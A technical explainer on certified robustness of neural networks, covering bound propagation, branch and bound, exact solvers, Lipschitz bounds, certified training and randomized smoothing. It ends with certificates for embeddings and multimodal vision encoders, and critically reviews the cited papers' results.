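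The lines for a neuron depend on the range of its input, so the verifier has to bound all the earlier layers first. Zhang and colleagues then find a certified radius by binary search, trying a larger radius when the proof succeeds and a smaller one when it fails. In 2018 this took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

### Branch and bound

The verifier can still prove the limit of 2.2 by considering two cases. If x1 + x2 is negative, h1 is 0. Since h2 is never negative, h1 − h2 is at most 0. If x1 + x2 is zero or more, h1 is exactly x1 + x2. The lower line for h2 then gives

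h1 − h2 ≤ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2 ≤ 2.

Every input belongs to one of these cases, so h1 − h2 never exceeds 2. The proof works without splitting the neuron that computes h2, although that neuron is undecided too.

This approach is called branch and bound, and most modern verifiers use it, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the general algorithm. The verifier keeps a list of open cases. It picks one, splits it, and computes bounds for each part. It discards a part if the bounds prove the property for that part, and otherwise puts it back on the list. The verifier stops with a proof when the list is empty, or with a counterexample if it finds an input that breaks the property.

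Once a case has no undecided neurons, the network is linear within it, and the verifier can compute the exact worst value. This makes the method complete. However, n undecided neurons can lead to as many as 2ⁿ cases, so checking them all may take too long to be practical.

A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the original square of radius 0.1 into four strips, each covering a quarter of x2's range, it can use intervals to prove that the score is at least 0.05 in every strip. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting inputs works well for small problems with few inputs, but is often inadequate for larger networks. Halving the range of every pixel in a 28-by-28 image once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

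Splitting a neuron restricts which inputs belong to a case, but ordinary linear bounds still cover the whole original box. Wang and colleagues' method, β-CROWN, takes the restriction into account. Suppose a case contains only the inputs with g(x) ≥ 0, and the verifier needs the lowest value of f(x) among them. For any number β ≥ 0,

lowest f(x) within the case ≥ lowest value of f(x) − βg(x) over the whole box.

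Subtracting βg(x) keeps the bound valid because βg(x) is zero or positive within the case, so the subtraction cannot raise the result there. For inputs outside the case, g(x) is negative and the subtraction raises the result, which makes those inputs less likely to determine the minimum. The verifier adjusts β in the same way as the slopes.

Branch and bound can prove stability for many more inputs than linear bounds alone. Wang and colleagues tested it on 200 images of handwritten digits, using an adversarially trained network. Linear bounds alone proved that the network's answer was correct and stable for 1.0% of the images, taking 0.1 seconds per image. Branch and bound raised this to 70.5%, taking 21 seconds per image. On 23.5% of the images, the network was already wrong or an attack found a failure, so no sound verifier could have exceeded 76.5%. The number of cases averaged about 208,000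 per property on one photo classifier and 41 on another.

Tighter bounds can reduce the need for splitting. The method in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) does no splitting, yet it outperforms strong branch-and-bound verifiers on the paper's benchmarks.

### Exact encodings

Another option is to translate the whole problem into a form that a general-purpose solver accepts. Mixed-integer programming finds the best solution to a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU gets a variable δ, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For a ReLU with input z between −1 and 3 and output h, the encoding that Bunel and colleagues present becomes

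h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 3δ, h ≤ z + 1 − δ.

If δ is 1, h must be at least z and at most z, so h equals z. If δ is 0, h must be 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly, and the solver can compute the true worst value of the output.

If δ could be a fraction, the last two constraints would combine into h ≤ 0.75z + 0.75, the upper line from the linear bounds. Linear bounds thus come from dropping the requirement that δ be a whole number, and splitting a neuron restores that requirement for that neuron's δ.

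Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. To verify a property of a network, one uses a solver to search for a counterexample. If none exists, the property holds. *Reluplex* (2017) adapted this approach to ReLU networks and tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The algorithm starts with values that may violate some constraints and repairs them one at a time, temporarily allowing a ReLU's output to differ from the correct value for its input. If it has to repair the same ReLU too often, it splits the problem into two cases for that neuron.

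Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex is a form of branch and bound with looser bounds. For the ReLU above, it uses h ≤ 3 instead of the sloping upper line, so it can rule out fewer cases early. Zhang and colleagues note that Reluplex could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons.

Exact solvers remain useful for small problems. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. On larger ones, it uses optimized linear bounds, branch and bound, and cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the bounds.

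### Bounds on hidden layers

A verifier bounds the final score by computing a range for every hidden neuron. β-CROWN computes each range by treating the neuron as the output of a shorter network. The same methods can therefore certify a representation. *Provably robust deep generative models* (2020), for example, carries intervals through an encoder, a network that compresses its input, to bound the resulting representation.

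In the small network at radius 0.1, the intervals place h in a box centered on (0.7, 0.3) and extending 0.2 in each direction. The corners are √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.283 from the center, so this box certifies that h moves by at most 0.283 in the L2 norm. But changing x1 by d1 and x2 by d2 moves h by (d1 + d2, d1 − d2), which has length √2·√(d1² + d2²). Neither change exceeds 0.1 in size, so the true limit is 0.2.

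The decision cannot change as long as h moves by less than about 0.21. The true limit on h's movement is small enough to certify the decision, but the interval bound is too large.

The box is loose because no allowed input can reach its corners. Bounding h1 + h2 and h1 − h2 as well removes these corners. The sum and the difference each change by at most 0.2, which leaves a diamond whose farthest points are 0.2 from the center. Linear bounds on h1 and h2 separately would not help, because their individual ranges are already exact.

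A verifier cannot bound every combination of thousands of coordinates, but someone who relies on a probe can bound just the one combination that the probe uses. In the small network, the probe's value is h1 − h2 − 0.5, which equals 2x2 − 0.5 near the reference input. It stays negative up to a radius of 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the decision. Linear bounds prove this for the full 0.05, while intervals prove it only up to 0.025.

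### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant gives a cheaper bound on how far a representation can move:

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖.

In the L2 norm, a layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L for the network. This calculation needs to run only once, and the result holds for every input and radius.

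In the small network, the first layer stretches every vector by √2 and the readout has a constant of √2, so the product is 2. The reference input has a score of 0.3, so the decision is safe for any change with an L2 length below 0.3/2 = 0.15, which happens to be the exact limit. At L-infinity radius 0.1, the L2 length of the input change is at most 0.1√2, so h can move by at most √2 × 0.1√2 = 0.2, which is also exact.

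The result is so good because the first layer stretches all directions equally, which most layers don't do. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But the product of the separate constants is 100, which would make the certified radius 100 times too small.

Even a Lipschitz bound that covers only the neighborhood of each input can be very loose. Zhang and colleagues compared Fast-Lip, which computes such bounds, with CROWN. On a seven-layer photo classifier, the average certified L2 radius was 0.004 with Fast-Lip and 0.075 with CROWN, and both took about 20 seconds per image.

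Designers can reduce the loss by choosing layers that preserve the length of vectors. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) uses such layers in the part of a classifier that computes the representation. If the decision is safe whenever the representation moves by less than R, it is also safe whenever the input moves by less than R/L. Length-preserving layers make L equal to 1, so the same radius R applies to the input. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) concludes that Lipschitz bounds are loose for typical networks but can be tight for networks trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small.

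### Training a network to have tight bounds

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including the verifier's bounds in the training objective. Gowal and colleagues do this with intervals. For each training image, they compute the worst-case scores, which combine the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class. They then minimize

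κ × (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores),

where the loss measures how far the scores are from favoring the correct class. Training begins with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, so that the network first learns the task itself. The researchers then gradually lower κ to 0.5 and increase the radius, because training is unstable otherwise.

The small network shows how changing the weights can tighten the bounds. Near the reference input, the simpler network ReLU(2x1) − 0.7 computes the same score without using x2, so there are no x2 terms to cancel. Interval bounds now certify the decision up to the full radius of 0.15. Elsewhere, the two networks can give different classes. At (0.3, 0.5), the original scores 0.1 and outputs class A, while the simpler one scores −0.1 and outputs class B. Weights that make the bounds tighter may therefore fit the task less well,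 and Gowal and colleagues tune their training to balance accuracy against provable stability.

Verified error is the share of test images for which the network was wrong or an exact solver could not prove the answer stable within its time limit. For handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 30% of the brightness range, verified error fell to 8.05%, from a previous best of 19.32%. For small color photographs, it was still 67.96%, even though each pixel could change by only about 3%.

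Certified training can also target the representation. Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, add a term to the training objective that keeps the hidden layers' intervals small. Smaller intervals lower the certified limit on how far the representation can move. But a network could also shrink its intervals by scaling down all its activations, which would reduce the differences between classes by the same factor and make the decision no safer.

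## Randomized smoothing and the certified radius

Bound propagation follows the perturbation set through every layer, and its bounds get looser with depth. Li and colleagues report that linear bounds cannot certify a useful radius for networks with more than about ten layers. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a radius within which the input can move without changing that answer. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it holds for any size and architecture.

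The noise is Gaussian: each coordinate of the input gets its own random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed model outputs the class that the original network chooses most often on these noisy copies. Suppose class A gets a share pA of the votes and no other class gets more than pB. Then the smoothed model also outputs A for every input closer than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

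in the L2 norm. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With pA = 0.9, pB = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

### Why the vote cannot shift faster

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input. Moving the input by a distance t moves the whole cloud by t. Points ahead of the input become more likely to be sampled and points behind it less likely, and the size of this effect depends only on how far ahead or behind a point lies.

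Suppose class A holds 90% of the original cloud. A loses the most votes after the move if it holds everything behind a flat wall perpendicular to the move and nothing beyond it. The wall must stand 1.28σ ahead of the input to have 90% of the cloud behind it. In any other arrangement, A has some points beyond the wall and lacks some equally likely points behind it. Swapping them keeps A's share at 90% before the move but lowers it afterward.

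After the move, the wall is 1.28σ − t ahead of the input, and A's share is Φ(1.28 − t/σ). That share falls to one half when t reaches 1.28σ, which is 0.64 in the example. In general, A keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − t/σ) of the votes. By the same argument, a rival gets at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + t/σ). These two bounds are equal when t = R, so A wins whenever t < R.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) expresses this as a Lipschitz bound, in which Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Smoothing therefore gives any network a known Lipschitz constant without calculations on its weights. Cohen and colleagues also show that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius, because a network with exactly this decision boundary would change its answer just beyond R.

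### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so the certificate relies on sampling. Cohen and colleagues run the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the leading class, then on 100,000 new copies to estimate its share. From the count they calculate a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true pA with probability at most α, usually set to 0.001. They also assume that all remaining votes go to a single rival, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). If the lower bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

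When 90,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for A, the lower bound on pA is about 0.897, which reduces the radius in the example only from 0.64 to 0.63. Sampling reduces the radius much more when the vote is nearly unanimous. Even if all n copies vote for A, the lower bound is only α^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 here. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even for a network that always answers A and so is stable at any distance. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all voting for A.

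*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate (α = 0.001) makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering α requires many more samples. In fact, doubling the number of samples is enough to make α a thousand times smaller while keeping the same limit on the radius. But no finite number of samples brings α to zero, so smoothing cannot meet a requirement for absolute certainty.

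Even basic certification takes a lot of compute. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify a single ImageNet photograph. At that speed, certifying 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026). Predicting an image's label without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the smoothed model then abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

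### What the certificate covers

The certificate guarantees that, at one input, the smoothed model's answer stays the same for every additive change with an L2 length below R. The 0.1% chance of error comes from the random noise used to compute the certificate. That chance does not depend on how someone chooses the change, so the guarantee covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

The certified radius proves nothing about the original network. With σ = 0.1, the small network from earlier assigns about 93.54% of the noisy copies of the reference input to class A, which gives the smoothed model a certified radius of about 0.152. But the original network's decision can change at a distance of 0.15. At (0.349, 0.2), which is 0.151 from the reference input, the original outputs B while the smoothed model still outputs A. A company that certified the smoothed model but deployed the original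 would have no guarantee about the model it deployed.

The certificate covers the model's decision, not its representation. Since the theorem allows any function, the vote could instead be on whether a probe raises an alarm. Researchers also add the noise to a representation or a rotation angle, which changes what the certificate covers.

The deployed smoothed model must also estimate its vote by sampling. The vote can be almost tied near the edge of the certified ball, and Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit this to make the model abstain often. A service that must always answer could therefore fail even though the certificate is valid.

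Small changes to the voting procedure can invalidate the formula. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) considers systems that discard some noisy copies before voting, for instance because the network is not confident about them. If a system discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest vote for A, only 9% of all copies vote for A. The share of discarded copies can also change as the input moves, which the theorem does not allow for. In one of the paper's examples, using the vote share among the remaining copies gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.1. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives the correct radius of 0.1.

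A valid certificate also does not show that an input is genuine. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that someone may have altered the input before the system certifies it, in which case the certificate protects the wrong answer. They add that certificates help attackers by narrowing where they need to search, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

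### Noise, accuracy and image size

For a given vote, adding more noise increases the certified radius but makes images harder to recognize. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images to reduce this problem. Even so, the smoothed model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with at least a given certified radius. With the best noise level for each radius, it was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a change of length 1.0 could alter 100 pixel values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each.

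Later systems remove the noise before classifying the image. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) do this with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. The model sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly and distorts the image, so they searched for noise that led to especially confusing distortions and trained the classifier on the resulting images. Certified accuracy reached 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 40% at 2.0.

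They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested a similar combination on 2,048 images without retraining the classifier and got a certified accuracy of 52% at radius 0.5.

The sampling limit also affects these results. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image, which limits the certified radius to about 3.2σ. With σ = 0.5 they could certify a radius of at most 1.6, so the result for radius 2.0 required σ = 1.0. That lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 79% to 68%.

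Smoothing is much weaker when the requirement uses the L-infinity norm. If all d coordinates change by ε, the L2 length of the change is ε√d, so an L2 radius of R guarantees an L-infinity radius of only R/√d. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so √d is about 388. An L2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of only 0.0013 to every coordinate, about a third of one brightness step.

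In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that for a broad class of methods that add independent noise to each coordinate, the largest L-infinity radius they can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d or faster as the input dimension d grows. They also proved that Gaussian noise is close to the best choice in this class.

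More noise might offset some of this loss. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images stay recognizable at higher noise levels, because averaging neighboring pixels reduces the noise. Averaging each block of four pixels halves it. If an image has twice the resolution in each direction but no extra detail that the classifier needs, σ can double, which doubles the L2 radius and cancels out the doubling of √d.

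The formula for the L2 radius does not contain the input dimension d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on this radius that includes a factor of 1/√d and a factor for the typical length of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that length grows in proportion to √d, so the dependence on d cancels and the limit is consistent with the formula.

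### Cheaper certificates with a weaker guarantee

Two methods from 2026 avoid most of the sampling by learning from inputs that a system has already certified. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from the unaltered input in a single pass. Its predictions can be too high, so they choose a safety margin δ by comparing the predictions with sampled votes on a separate set of inputs. If the second network predicts a top share of q, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

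On image benchmarks, certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing. After about 100,000 queries, the method saves more computation than its training used. However, the radius is guaranteed to be valid, with high probability, only for a new input drawn from the same distribution as those used to choose δ, which excludes inputs an attacker has already altered.

Zargarbashi and colleagues' proxy certificate adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and approves the answer if the network's confidence is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, they run ordinary smoothing on 200 to 500 unlabeled inputs and check how often the proxy would approve an input that smoothing could not certify. An attack could make such false approvals more common, but the smoothing theorem limits the increase, so they set the threshold strictly enough to keep false approvals below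 5% even under attack.

In the experiments, certifying an ImageNet photograph with the proxy took one pass, plus 50 to find the majority answer, compared with 2,000 for ordinary smoothing. At radius 0.14, the proxy accepted 56% of images, while ordinary smoothing certified 70%. At radius 0.5, the figures were 29% and 55%, and at 0.75 the proxy accepted none.

The allowance for attacks explains this steep decline. With σ = 0.5, keeping false approvals below 5% under attack requires a rate on unaltered inputs below 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at radius 0.5 and 0.08% at radius 0.75. A sample of 500 inputs is too small to establish a rate as low as 0.08%.

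The 5% is an average over future inputs. An ordinary certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong for any given input, whereas the proxy could be wrong much more often for a rare class as long as it does better on others. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, including those the proxy rejects. If it approves only 29% of inputs, about one approval in six could be false without violating the guarantee. The measured rate of false approvals was far lower, at 0.26% of all inputs, or about one approval in 110.

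Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy where occasional errors are tolerable, such as in auditing large datasets. It can also serve as a first check, with ordinary smoothing run only on the inputs it rejects. At radius 0.14, this two-step procedure took an average of 829 passes per image and approved 72% of images, slightly more than ordinary smoothing certified, because the total includes the proxy's false approvals.

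## Certifying the representation itself

Voting on whether a probe raises an alarm certifies only that probe, whereas a limit on how far the representation can move would cover every readout, including probes not yet trained. Voting can't provide this limit because it needs a short list of possible answers, and the representation differs slightly for every noisy copy of the input. Researchers instead take a center or an average of the noisy representations and prove a limit on how far it can move.

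### The center of the noisy outputs

In *Center Smoothing*, Kumar and Goldstein (2021) run a network on many noisy copies of an input and look for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs. Its center is the smoothed output. The outputs can be vectors, images or sets, as long as the distance between them obeys the triangle inequality.

Suppose the input can move by up to ε. Let R be the radius of a ball around the original smoothed output that contains more than half of the noisy outputs wherever the input moves within that limit. After the input moves, the new smoothed output is the center of the smallest ball that contains half of the noisy outputs. This ball's radius is at most R, because the first ball already contains more than half. The two balls' shares of the outputs add up to more than 100%, so the balls must have a point in common. Each center is within R of that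 point, so the smoothed output moves by at most 2R.

The smoothing theorem gives the size of the first ball, because it limits the share of outputs inside a fixed ball just as it limits a class's share of the votes. To keep more than half of the outputs after the input moves by ε, the ball must start with a share above Φ(ε/σ), which is 84% for ε = σ and 98% for ε = 2σ.

This bound can be loose, as it is for the small network. With σ = 0.1, 84% of the noisy representations of the reference input lie within 0.27 of (0.7, 0.3). The certificate for an input change of 0.1 therefore allows the representation to move by 0.54, although the center moves by only about 0.14. Even for an input change of zero the formula gives 0.33, because the ball has to hold half of the noisy outputs. The decision is safe only while h moves by less than 0.21, so the certificate can't guarantee the decision at this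 noise level. With σ = 0.02, the bound for an input change of 0.04 is 0.16, which is below that limit.

The bound is even looser in practice. Finding the smallest ball exactly is too slow for many distances, so Kumar and Goldstein choose the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others. This increases the bound from 2R to 3R, which raises the 0.16 to at least 0.23, again too large to certify the decision. Better approximations exist for the L2 norm. For cosine distance, which obeys the triangle inequality only up to a factor of two, the bound becomes 10R. Because R is estimated from a sample, each certificate also has up to a 1% chance of being wrong.

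Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on a network that draws a box around each face in a photograph. They measured overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The median certificate over 50 photographs guaranteed at least 80% overlap with the original box for input changes with an L2 length of up to 0.5, with noise set to half that length. Smoothing and certifying took one to three minutes per example.

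### Averages of unit vectors

Kumar and Goldstein chose a center because a few extreme outputs can drag an average a long way. That can't happen if every representation has length 1, as in many systems that compare embeddings. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, prove that the average g(x) of such embeddings over noisy copies of x satisfies

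‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ ≤ √(2/π) · ‖x′ − x‖/σ ≈ 0.80 ‖x′ − x‖/σ.

When the input moves a tiny distance, each noisy copy's weight in the average changes in proportion to z/σ², where z is how far ahead of the input the copy lies in the direction of the move. Each copy contributes a vector of length 1, so the average changes by at most the mean absolute value of z, divided by σ², per unit of movement. For Gaussian noise, that mean is σ√(2/π), which gives the formula. The bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels or embedding coordinates. Unlike the center-smoothing bound, it also shrinks to zero with the input change.

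Few-shot learning means recognizing classes from a handful of labeled examples. The system averages the embeddings of each class's examples into a prototype, and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. If c1 is the nearest prototype and c2 the second nearest, the distance from g to the boundary between them is

γ = (‖g − c2‖² − ‖g − c1‖²) / (2‖c2 − c1‖).

The embedding has to move by at least γ before c2 becomes the nearer prototype, so dividing γ by 0.80/σ gives a certified radius of about 1.25γσ around the input. Suppose σ is 1, the prototypes are 0.7 apart, and g is 0.5 from the first and 0.8 from the second. Then γ is 0.28 and the certified radius is 0.35.

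The paper prints this formula with the norm in the denominator squared, in both the theorem and the algorithm. In the example, that would give a radius of 0.50, which is too large to be valid. The printed formula gives too large a radius whenever the two prototypes are less than 1 apart. If the researchers' code follows the printed algorithm, some of the radii they report are not certificates.

Pautov and colleagues treat sampling error more carefully. An average over a finite sample differs slightly from the true average, and this error inflates the squared distance to a prototype. They therefore compute two averages from separate batches of noise, subtract the prototype from each, and take the dot product of the results. The errors in the two batches are independent, so they cancel on average. If the confidence intervals for the two nearest prototypes overlap, the procedure draws more noisy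 copies, up to 500,000, and abstains if the intervals still overlap. On three image collections, it abstained on 1.2% to 3.8% of images.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense with a similar name that adds noise to the vectors a language model computes for each token of a prompt. The evidence for this defense is a lower rate of successful attacks, not a certified radius.

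### A bound on the angle

In a multimodal language model, a vision encoder usually converts each image into a representation that the language model reads. An attacker who alters a few pixel values can distort that representation enough to make the model describe something that isn't in the image. *Feature-Space Adversarial Robustness Certification for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies the encoder's output with a method called Feature-Space Smoothing.

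They scale the encoder's output f(x) to length 1 and define a smoothed encoder f̂(x) as the average of f over noisy copies of x. They also give each input a robustness score,

Ŝ(x) = ½ (1 + average of cos(f(x + noise), f(x))).

The score is 1 if noise never changes the direction of the feature vector, and ½ if noisy features are on average perpendicular to the original. For every changed input x′ within L2 distance ε of x, they prove that

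cos(f̂(x′), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(x)) − ε/σ) − 1.

The proof converts each noisy copy's cosine similarity to (1 + cosine)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as a fractional vote for "same". The argument about a cloud of noisy copies also works for fractional votes, so moving the input by ε can lower the average from Ŝ to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − ε/σ). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a lower bound on the average cosine, which equals the dot product of f̂(x′) with f(x) because the individual vectors have length 1. Dividing that dot product by the length of f̂(x′) gives the cosine between f̂(x′) and f(x). An average of unit vectors is never longer than 1, so the division cannot lower a positive value. This step fails if the bound is negative, but a negative bound would be of little use.

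Suppose the average cosine under noise is 0.8, so that Ŝ = 0.9, and let σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, subtracting ε/σ = 0.5 leaves 0.78, and Φ(0.78) is 0.78. The certified cosine is about 0.57, an angle of 56 degrees.

This compares the smoothed feature of the changed input with the original encoder's feature of the unchanged input, which suits a language model trained on the original encoder's features. A probe that always reads the smoothed encoder needs a comparison of f̂(x) with f̂(x′), for which Pautov and colleagues' theorem gives a better bound. In the same example, it limits the movement of the smoothed feature to 0.40. Since the smoothed feature of the unchanged input has a length of at least 0.8, it can turn by at most 30 degrees.

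### What the experiment certified

Xia and colleagues tested CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, three encoders trained to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings, without changing their weights. For each of 2,500 ImageNet photographs, they estimated Ŝ from 10,000 noisy copies and computed the radius within which the certified cosine stays above 0.5.

Because these encoders never trained on heavily noisy images, their features change a lot under noise and the radii are small. The researchers therefore added two small networks, a denoiser that cleans the image before the encoder and a mapper that corrects the features after it. They trained both to bring noisy features closer to the clean ones. With σ = 0.5, the results were:

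| Encoder | Average radius, encoder alone | Average radius with denoiser and mapper | Certified at ε = 0.5 | Withstood the attack at ε = 0.5 | Withstood the attack at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 | 37.2% | 100% | 100% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 56.4% | 100% | 100% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 | 0.363 | 22.0% | 92.2% | 57.2% |

The last three columns give the share of photographs whose cosine, with the denoiser and mapper in place, was proven to stay above 0.5 or stayed above it under the strongest attack the researchers tried. The attack was a gradient search with full access to all the networks. For CLIP, the certified share falls to 0.8% at ε = 0.75, but 98% of photographs stayed above the threshold under attack even at ε = 2. The researchers trained the denoiser and mapper on 5,000 other photographs from the same 50 ImageNet categories as the test images, so the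 gain may be smaller for other kinds of pictures.

All of these input changes are tiny. The attack limits elsewhere in the paper, such as 16/255, imply that brightness runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, shifting every value in a 224-by-224 color image by one brightness level is a change with an L2 length of about 1.5, more than three times CLIP's average radius. Raising one color value of one pixel from zero to full brightness is a change of length 1, which also exceeds that radius.

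The reported radii don't seem to account for sampling error. Xia and colleagues use a lower confidence bound on the vote share for the ordinary voting method they compare against, but for their own method they use the estimated score itself. The radii are therefore good estimates, but not certificates with a known chance of error. Hoeffding's inequality, which Pautov and colleagues use, gives a simple correction. With 10,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, it lowers the score by 0.019, and the certified cosine in the worked example drops from 0.57 to 0.50. A correction that took account of how little the scores vary would probably lower the score much less.

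### From a bounded feature to a fixed decision

A cosine of 0.5 allows the feature vector to turn by 60 degrees. Xia and colleagues work out how large a turn a decision can survive in retrieval, where a system picks the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine with the image's. Suppose the best caption has a cosine of a with the image, a rival has b, and the two captions have a cosine of ρ with each other. The best caption is certain to stay ahead of this rival if the feature keeps a cosine with its original direction above

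√(1 − (a − b)² / (2(1 − ρ))).

The formula comes from finding the direction closest to the image's feature among those equally similar to both captions. With a = 0.30, b = 0.25 and ρ = 0.7, the threshold is about 0.998, so the feature can turn by less than 4 degrees. To certify even the smallest input change, Ŝ would have to be above 0.9989. CLIP's average radius of 0.455 corresponds to a score of about 0.94. With 10,000 copies, the Hoeffding correction alone would rule out a certificate here, even if noise had no effect on the features.

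The researchers nevertheless report certified retrieval on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. With CLIP and σ = 0.25, the system found a correct caption for 56.1% of unaltered images, and they certify 19.6% at ε = 0.125 and 9.3% at ε = 0.5. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. At the same noise level and ε = 0.5, not one ImageNet photograph in a thousand had a certified cosine above 0.5, yet the researchers report that COCO images mostly need a high cosine because their captions resemble each other. The two tests used different photographs, but that seems unlikely to explain why so many more COCO images met a much stricter requirement.

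Classification went better. The researchers trained a small extra layer on top of each encoder, which turns the feature into a new unit vector and compares it with one learned prototype per category. With CLIP and σ = 0.5, they certified the correct label for 72.6% of images at ε = 0.5, almost the same as the 73.3% they got from ordinary voting. (The voting figure includes an allowance for sampling error, so the comparison slightly favors the new method.)

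That 72.6% is about twice the share of photographs whose CLIP feature kept a certified cosine above 0.5. Xia and colleagues explain that a label needs only the ranking of the categories to stay the same, so the feature can drift without doing harm. This can only be part of the explanation, because with 50 well-separated prototypes, even a vector that points exactly at its own prototype can turn by only about 45 degrees before another is equally close. That is a stricter limit than the 60 degrees allowed by a cosine of 0.5. The extra layer's output must therefore be steadier under noise than CLIP's own feature, presumably because training made the layer discard everything except the category. The label certificate is useful, but it depends on the stability of this new vector, so it doesn't help another program that reads CLIP's feature directly.

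The only evidence for a complete multimodal model comes from attacks. The researchers put the smoothed encoder into the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B and used it to classify 500 images. The attacker could change every color value by up to 16 brightness levels, far beyond any certified radius. Under the strongest attack, accuracy was 3.8% with the original encoder and 87.2% with the smoothed one. In a captioning test, averaging over eight noisy copies instead of using one raised the time per image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds.

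The same experiment shows why cosines should be interpreted cautiously. Under that attack, the smoothed encoder's features had an average cosine of 0.600 with the features of the unaltered images. TeCoA, an encoder that other researchers had adversarially trained for robustness, averaged slightly higher at 0.626, but LLaVA's accuracy with it was only 29.0%. Xia and colleagues argue that adversarial training had already shifted TeCoA's features away from those the language model was trained to use, and that the attack made the mismatch worse. Since the average cosines were nearly the same, the difference in accuracy probably came from the direction in which the features moved.

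### Certificates for human-readable concepts

A concept bottleneck model uses a list of human-readable concepts, such as the color of a bird's wing, to choose its label. A certificate that these concepts are stable would be much easier to interpret than one that bounds the angle between feature vectors. *Interpretable but Fragile?*, from September 2026, applies randomized smoothing to such models, but its certificates cover only the label, so the concepts can still change.

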